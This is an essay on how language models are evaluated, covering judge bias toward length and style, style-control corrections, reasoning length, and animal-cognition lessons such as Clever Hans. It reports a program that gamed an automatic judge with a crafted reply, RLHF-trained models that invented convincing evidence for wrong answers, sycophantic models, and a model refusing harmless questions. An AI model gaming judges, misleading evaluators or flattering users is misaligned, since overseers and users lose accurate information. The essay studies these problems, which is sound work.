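The instructions to the model judges listed level of detail as a criterion, so their preference for length was not simply a mistake. But GPT-4 sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one, even after detecting the errors.

A model can also win without answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every request. Replies that merely praised their own accuracy and clarity won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A reply written to interfere with how the judge read the comparison scored 86.5% after a correction for length, while the best verified score for a genuine model was 57.5%. Any human reader would have rejected this reply, and its prose was not sophisticated, so the result exposes a security flaw in the judge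 rather than a preference for elaborate writing. Like the nonsense essays that e-rater scored highly, it also shows that a worthless answer can get a high score.

### Correcting for length and layout

Dubois and colleagues found that they could change a model's win rate just by asking it to write more or less. One version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% when they asked it to be concise, 50% with no such instruction and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices:

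x = difference in quality + length effect × difference in length + adjustment for the request

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The adjustment allows for some requests being harder for one model than for another. The formula also scales the difference in length so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. After estimating each part of the formula from the data, they set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the win rate.

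Suppose a model's answers are a little worse than the baseline's, which lowers x by 0.5, but much longer, which raises it by 0.8. If we ignore the adjustment for the request, x is 0.3 and the model wins 57% of the time. Without the length term, x is −0.5 and the win rate drops to 38%.

With this correction, the three scores for the same version of GPT-4 ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model with unusually long answers dropped eight places. The correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the corrected test matches human votes better, but those votes also have a length bias.

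LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar correction, called style control, to the human votes. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, started with a regression that gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths. It then added style:

x = strength of model A − strength of model B + Σ (style effect × style difference)

The sum covers differences between the two answers in the numbers of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, then put the features on a common scale. Before that scaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The strengths from this regression are estimates of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

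Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, while the three formatting features ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. That is a modest advantage in one comparison, but it can move a model many places in a ranking where scores are close.

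| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart. The top model stayed first, so style alone did not explain its rank. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive.

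### Training on graders' approval

Developers also use graders' choices to train models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If graders tend to accept persuasive errors, this process could train the model to make such errors.

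Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, they rewarded a language model using two predictors of human judgment, one trained on ratings of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, to imitate how people check code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

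| | Stories, task-specific ratings | Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators chose between two answers to each story question, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

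The training setup may have caused much of this. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The model that predicted ratings was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it, and the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code also cut off around a third of the programming problems.

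When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while getting worse. They reran only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original experiment is still good evidence that people in a hurry can believe well-argued errors, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such errors.

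Later studies looked at flattery, which raises approval more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated answers from a sycophantic model, which affirmed whatever they already believed, 9% higher in quality than answers from a model that did not, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

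People may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI lower for respect than a strongly flattering one (3.66 against 4.47), but they did not rate an ordinary assistant significantly differently from either flattering version. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would have reason to soften its corrections, even accurate ones.

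### How biased are model judges now?

Weaker judges are generally more biased towards length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters was more likely than one with 70 billion to prefer an answer lengthened only with copied and pasted text. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of the effect of meaningless padding fell from 0.547 for a very small judge to about 0.13 for much stronger ones. Collecting more votes was a poor substitute for using a better judge. Five votes instead of one raised the small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to share the same errors.

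The 2026 studies disagree about how much length still matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot answers and found correlations between length and verdict of no more than about 0.01. They warn against generalising from this result because they used only one set of grading instructions. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so results this uniformly close to zero may partly reflect how they calculated the correlations.

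*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger association. Four judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they can include more of the article. The study had no independent measure of which summary was better.

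The type of extra text probably explains part of the disagreement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates answers that were merely expanded from answers that were longer because they were complete. On expanded answers, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured length, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models correctly chose the longer one in 88 to 100% of cases.

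Newer judges may even penalise padding too heavily. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 the same pairs of answers, with changes that should not have affected the verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalised it so much that they often chose the worse answer when the better one was padded. The newer judges reacted to an emotional tone or an invented citation at least as strongly as the older ones did. Lukassen and colleagues also tested a newer type of judge that returns only a probability for each answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the accuracy of a typical judge of this type from 99% to 42%.

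It is hard to say how much of this is bias. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, and a careful judge might have been right to distrust the invented citations that were implausible. In the padding and tone tests, both answers were correct and the better one was just clearer, so those tests do not show that the judges preferred errors.

The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, after subtracting changes due to chance, swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. When Zarei and colleagues' judges, mostly older or cheaper models, had to pick the better of two summaries, they chose the same position in both orders for 24 to 53% of pairs. The summaries were similar, so the judges had little besides position on which to base a choice.

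Norman and colleagues tested how well AI judges recognise correct answers, using 350 pairs of answers with objective labels. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the correct answer 66.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, scored 95.6% and 96.4%. Yet all three had similar rates of agreement with human preferences, at 83 to 85%. Evaluating judges by their agreement with human votes can therefore miss a large improvement in their ability to recognise a correct answer.

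A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can mislead a judge that cannot easily check the answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to incorrect maths solutions. All 14 judges were susceptible, and even the most resistant, GPT-4o, gave scores up to 4.2% higher. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that handle images as well as text. Telling these judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%, although the benefit varied between models.

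Better recognition of errors matters only if the final score reflects it. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. A developer could therefore get these judges to prefer a model more often without improving what those measures test.

### When style is part of the quality

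Removing every effect of style from a rating would discard some of what makes an answer useful. A clear answer is easier to follow, and a list may help someone carry out instructions. Clarity also makes errors easier to find. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could easily spot a mistake in a program with well-separated parts, but had to rely on a few tests when the code was tangled.

The regression identifies which features accompany winning answers, but not why readers liked them. Suppose one model shows its working in 300 words and another gives only the result in 30. Readers may prefer the first because they can check it, but the regression could attribute some of that preference to length and remove it. LMSYS gives a similar example, in which a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, says that answers with a more positive tone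 may also be better.

Correcting for length can also reward bad answers. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge gave this nearly useless set a win rate of 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of the answers being short. An extra constraint on the length effect lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

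Whether a correction for style goes too far depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing an assistant may reasonably want to know which one people prefer, even if layout is part of the reason. Someone estimating capability has more reason to remove the effect of features that a developer can add easily, such as bold text or padding, but should still give credit for a complete explanation. Randomised experiments that change only the style could help separate its effect from that of the content, and LMSYS planned to run some.

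Style control cannot correct for errors that graders fail to notice. If an imitation model's answers have the same length, headings and lists as ChatGPT's, the regression has no style difference to remove. The model's rating will then stay too high if graders miss its factual errors.

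## Can a highly capable system give plain or short output?

Graders who reward length and polish can also underrate a capable system whose output is plain. Chess gives an extreme example. A player usually has about 35 legal moves to choose from. If a beginner picks one at random, then for someone who can see the board, each move has an entropy of

log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 bits

A strong chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has a move entropy of 0 bits once the position is known. Ranking players by move entropy would put a beginner whose moves vary above this program, even though the program would win practically every game between them.

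Low entropy doesn't indicate strength either. A player who always makes the first legal move in alphabetical order also scores 0 bits but plays terribly.

Stockfish, the most popular chess program, behaves much like this example. According to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), it is stronger than the world champion at its top setting and adds randomness to its moves when users set it to play below full strength. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) treats a human player's strength as the ability to tell the best move from the second best. A player who can't see the difference might play either move, which raises the entropy.

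A capable language model can also give less varied output than a weaker one. Suppose two models each answer "What is 17 × 23?" many times. One can multiply and gives 391 every time, so its answers have an entropy of 0 bits. If the other guesses among eight equally likely numbers, its answers have an entropy of 3 bits.

More capable models don't necessarily write more. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of difficulty and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most.

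### Does longer reasoning go with correct answers?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on a set of mathematics problems, two models' wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and their correct ones fewer than 3,000. Writing more may not have caused the errors, because models tend to write more when a question is hard.

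| Questions | Tokens per answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 5,000 | 30 | 70 |

The correct answers average 2,000 tokens and the wrong ones 4,500, but length is unrelated to correctness within the easy questions or within the hard ones.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, had two small models answer each competition problem 128 times. Longer answers to the same problem were less likely to be correct, usually because the model had made an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, and rarely recovered however much it wrote. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that when a model has attempted a problem several times, picking the shortest solution works well, while picking the longest does worse than a single attempt.

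In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) paired short and long answers from the same model that followed the same plan for the same question. The longer answer in each pair was at least 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. In one model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 before this pairing, but almost none within the pairs. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer answers to one set of mathematics problems were correct only 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter ones. The exceptions were five models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, whose longer answers were correct 1.9 points more often. Where length did help, the extra text tended to contain checks of the work. Restating or elaborating made no difference.

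Wang and Xu's team conclude from the negative correlation between length and accuracy that shorter reasoning tends to be more accurate, while Wang and Reid consider the correlation spurious. Both findings can hold if models write more after making a mistake, because pairing answers by plan removes many of those cases. Longer reasoning would then indicate a mistake without having caused it.

Other results are harder to reconcile. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model got right between 25 and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked at a moderate length. The method may account for some of this peak, because it compares each answer's length with the average for correct answers to the same question, and correct answers naturally cluster around their own average. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan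 and colleagues, 2026), the link between length and accuracy depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1's longest answers were much less accurate than its shorter ones, but Qwen3's accuracy hardly changed with length.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning the models needed. They took 1,880 correct answers from four models, cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could do without the last 61 to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and the test. A different model that read the same partial reasoning could do without only 31 to 60%, so the original models had probably worked out some answers without writing the steps down. Zhai and colleagues attribute the unneeded steps to training that rewards correct answers but does not penalise length.

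### Short proofs that are hard to find

Mathematics offers the clearest cases of short, valuable output, because a computer can check whether a result is correct. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

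In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Its three coordinates are

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

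The announced formula for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Anyone who knows some algebra can check it, but it was hard to find. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, calculates that making the determinant constant for a map of this degree seems to require satisfying about 1,300 equations. Three general polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. The post concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

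The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed, arguing that searching through polynomials is exactly what machines are good at and that a counterexample reveals much less than a proof that explains why something is true. That is a reasonable complaint about how much mathematicians learned from the result, but it doesn't mean the formula was easy to find, and the formula's length doesn't show how hard it was.

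A short proof can also take more work than a long one. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disrupted the expected pattern of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify the proof, often with AI help. One version is three pages long. Its author, Kevin Barreto, says he was looking for more elementary methods and the shorter length was a by-product.

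Automated provers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a program that had up to 600 seconds per problem to look for shorter proofs of 1,431 algebraic results. The average length fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5.

AI-written proofs often skip this extra work. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of the possible saving proofs achieved by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31%, compared with 73% for mathlib, a large library of proofs written mainly by people. Among proofs that did not use automated tools, the gap was smaller, at 55% compared with 86%. All the proofs passed the same checker, so the longer ones are no less correct.

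Long reasoning can also fail to produce an easy proof. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, asked six models to prove that pairs of short programs always give the same output. Of the 200 tasks, 21 had a one-line proof using standard automated tools. All six models failed on 13 of those 21, although the three general-purpose models typically wrote between 37,000 and 71,000 tokens on each task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written one program in every pair, but it didn't complete any of the proofs.

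### How tests miss what a model can do

Lin and Chen's models had one attempt at each proof and no feedback from the checker, so their scores may understate what the same models could do with feedback. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a proof, a checker called Lean tests it, and the model uses the feedback to try again. The most capable version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The two studies used different models and problems, so they cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the feedback.

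The same model can score differently depending on a question's format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one model scored 90% on a test of social bias with multiple-choice options and 99% on the same questions without them. But the paper also cites earlier work in which removing the options lowered accuracy on capability tests by about 25 percentage points.

A setting that keeps a model brief can hide an ability almost completely. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no problems, such as whether a network has a route between two points. With the reasoning setting at "none", accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew, but it was nearly perfect at every other setting. The final answer was a single yes or no at every setting, so its length did not show which one the model was using.

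*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting the length of reasoning raised scores on tests of understanding what other people believe, and that the best limit varied with the model and the test. An evaluator who tries only one reasoning length, whether short or long, may therefore underrate a model.

Prompts matter for long tasks too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that a suitable set of loops can cover every line in almost any network exactly twice. The prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in the effort. The proof was surprisingly short. A researcher who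 had only asked for a proof might have received an explanation that the problem was unsolved, although the article reports no such comparison.

Academic evaluations often omit details that readers need to spot this problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how research papers misrepresent the abilities of leading models, checked whether the papers reported details such as the reasoning mode, tools and prompting strategy. It warns that researchers may also underestimate models in other ways, such as by using a poor prompt.

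An evaluator who judges systems by their prose will also underrate those that work well but write little. Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report. One writes a thousand-word analysis, but its repair fails the project's tests. The other changes a single character, passes every test and reports "Fixed". Someone who reads only the messages will probably prefer the first agent, though running the code would show that the second did better. Counting an ape's calls can mislead similarly, because the count leaves out what the ape understands.

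### Where the complexity shows

A system capable of difficult work shows some complexity somewhere, but a single output may be too simple to contain it. Bennett designed logical depth to measure complex behaviour that has occurred, not the capacity for it. A powerful model that answers an easy question correctly may therefore produce nothing logically deep.

The complexity appears in how well many outputs fit their tasks. A guesser chooses between the same two answers as a model that can solve the yes-or-no problems, but would get 20 right in a row only about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Someone who saw the 20 answers without the questions could not tell the guesser from the model.

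The outputs have to depend on the input, and they also have to be good. A player who always makes the first legal move in alphabetical order responds to the position as consistently as a chess program does, but loses.

The Jacobian formula shows how exact the fit may need to be. If the 4 in its first line were a 5, the formula would be just as long and look as sophisticated, but it would no longer be a counterexample, because its determinant would be −2 at (0, 0, 0) and −108 at (1, 1, 0).

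## How can capability be tested without relying on how the output sounds?

Anyone can check the Jacobian formula by calculating its determinant, whatever they think of the prose around it. Most abilities are harder to check. Animal psychologists have dealt with this problem for more than a century because their subjects cannot explain what they know, and they learned one of their most useful lessons from a horse.

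### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans appeared to read, spell, recognise musical notes and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. He answered correctly for several people besides his owner, Mr von Osten, so a simple trick seemed unlikely. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both.

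| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the number on the card with trials in which the questioner did not, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures of the horse, Hans. When a card showed 8, Hans tapped 14 times while the questioner could not see it and 8 times once the questioner knew the number.

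Pfungst then looked for what Hans was using instead of arithmetic. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking, which set Hans tapping, and raised their heads a tiny amount when he reached the right number, which made him stop. Pfungst could control the horse's answers by making the same movements on purpose.

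Looser controls had misled earlier observers. Von Osten's first blinders were so small that in 39 of 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly, compared with 24% of the tests in which he definitely had not seen the questioner. An observer who counted the doubtful tests as "not seen" would have put his success rate without visual cues at about 53%.

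Hans had an unusual ability to read movements so small that onlookers missed them. His correct answers were good evidence of this ability, but they provided no evidence that he could do arithmetic.

Similar controls can also confirm an ability. The owners of Rico, a border collie, said he understood more than 200 words. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues laid out objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another, so the owner could not give the answer away by looking at the right object. Rico fetched the correct object 37 times out of 40. Guessing among ten objects would have produced about four correct fetches.

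Tests for language models can contain accidental cues too. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually right, a model can score well without understanding the questions.

### Expecting too little and demanding too much

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would account for it. This rule, now known as Morgan's canon, favours cue-reading over arithmetic as the explanation for the horse Clever Hans's answers. Morgan later added that the rule does not exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence for it.

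Morgan's canon does not prevent us from underestimating an animal or a machine. One way we do this is by judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, as *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for this mistake. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who expects near-perfect grammar from a neural network but overlooks the grammatical mistakes people make.

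A person or machine can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as they already do to infants and animals.

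Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested this with puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Without such tests, people could blame any failure on an obstacle. A claim of hidden ability therefore needs evidence from a version of the task in which the subject succeeds.

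A language model may fail a test because of the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model understands that someone can hold a false belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Format can also affect arithmetic, because models read long numbers in chunks of several digits. Splitting the digits into chunks from right to left, the direction people work when they add on paper, can greatly improve a model's sums.

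Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use "auxiliary oversight" to mean failing to notice obstacles that make a capable model fail a test. They compare such a model to a student who fails because of nerves, and a model that passes without the ability to a student who cheats. They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's method as incompetent because people would do the task differently. A strange method is still an ability if it works on new problems under proper controls. The horse Clever Hans also used a method unlike a person's, but his didn't qualify because it stopped working when the questioner didn't know the answer.

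### From animal laboratories to language models

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five principles for evaluating language models, drawn from research on animal cognition. They apply them to transitive inference, the ability to work out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Tests of transitive inference need careful controls. In a common version, an animal learns from separate pairs that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and gets food for picking the winner. The researcher then offers a new pair. Choosing A over E would prove little, because A has always earned food and E never has. B and D are a better test, because each earned food in one training pair and not in the other, so a simple count of rewards favours neither. Some more complex learning rules can still produce a preference for B without any reasoning, so researchers need further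 controls. With a language model, they also have to consider whether the same puzzle was in its training data.

Erica Cartmill, a co-author of Rane's who studies communication in apes and children, has argued that some apparent differences between human language and animal communication come from studying them in different ways. Researchers tend to look for fixed codes in animal signals while accepting that human speech is ambiguous and depends on context. Judging another kind of mind fairly would require studying it with methods similar to those used for humans.

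Anna Ivanova's *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs* (2025) is another attempt to apply principles from cognitive science to AI. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends it alongside the work on animals and quotes the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who points out that his field has long studied "another kind of alien intelligence: human children".

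*CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on tasks based on published laboratory protocols for rodents. The models get no task-specific instructions and receive only a numerical reward, much as a rat gets only food. An elegant explanation does not increase the reward.

### Results that someone can check

The simplest way to ignore style is to score what a system achieves. Software suits this because running a program shows a good deal about whether it works. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven coding agents about 100 expert-written engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Each agent tried each task five times and could earn partial credit. Of 699 agent-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned nothing on any run.

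The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were good at different tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Readers would miss this difference if they saw only an overall ranking or the models' reports, which were equally fluent.

Testing an agent thoroughly can cost hundreds of dollars, but a small, well-chosen set of tasks may be enough. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) used a benchmark of 500 coding tasks whose difficulty was known from earlier runs. The researchers chose each task based on how the agent had done so far, as some computerised school exams do. After 25 tasks, their predictions of the agent's score on all 500 were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when they used the plain success rate on 25 random tasks.

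### New tasks and altered ones

A correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning if the system may have seen the question before. One remedy is to change a familiar problem. In a classic puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. This takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only the goat, one crossing is enough, but a system relying on memory may still describe seven.

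*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. A language model assigned these causes, so the figure is approximate.

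Another way to test capability is to invent new tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July 2026 on 85 visual questions, such as counting the regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got only 3.5%, although it was among the strongest models on reasoning and coding. Three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores may be out of date. But they show how far a fluent, capable system can fall below people on an unfamiliar task.

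### Being right every time

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They arranged their questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, and asked every question six times. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the estimated chance that four attempts would all be right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. Multiplying the results for all four questions gives the chance that a model would get the whole family right in 16 attempts. A single slip on one question therefore cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

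| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models averaged 97% when scored on one attempt and 86% when scored on getting a question right in all 16 attempts. If their errors had been independent, the 16-attempt score would have been 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. It was much higher because a model that gets a question wrong tends to get the same question wrong again. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

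These figures do not show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried each question only once, and nobody tested them on the variants. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since people may also repeat their own errors. The question selection also disadvantaged the models, because the researchers kept questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed and at least three out of four people had solved.

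The test is better at showing where people's intuitions about AI are wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Someone who judged a model by how well it wrote about logic could easily overestimate its ability to count keys in a photograph.

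A strict consistency test can also confuse performance with competence. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Counting its refusals as correct would raise its score for answering correctly on all 16 attempts from 63% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for deciding whether to rely on the model but less sense for finding out what it can do.

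### Ability profiles

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a different task. A model that gets 80% on a mathematics test may have failed the hardest questions or some easy ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting whether a model will succeed on individual questions, including those of a new type.

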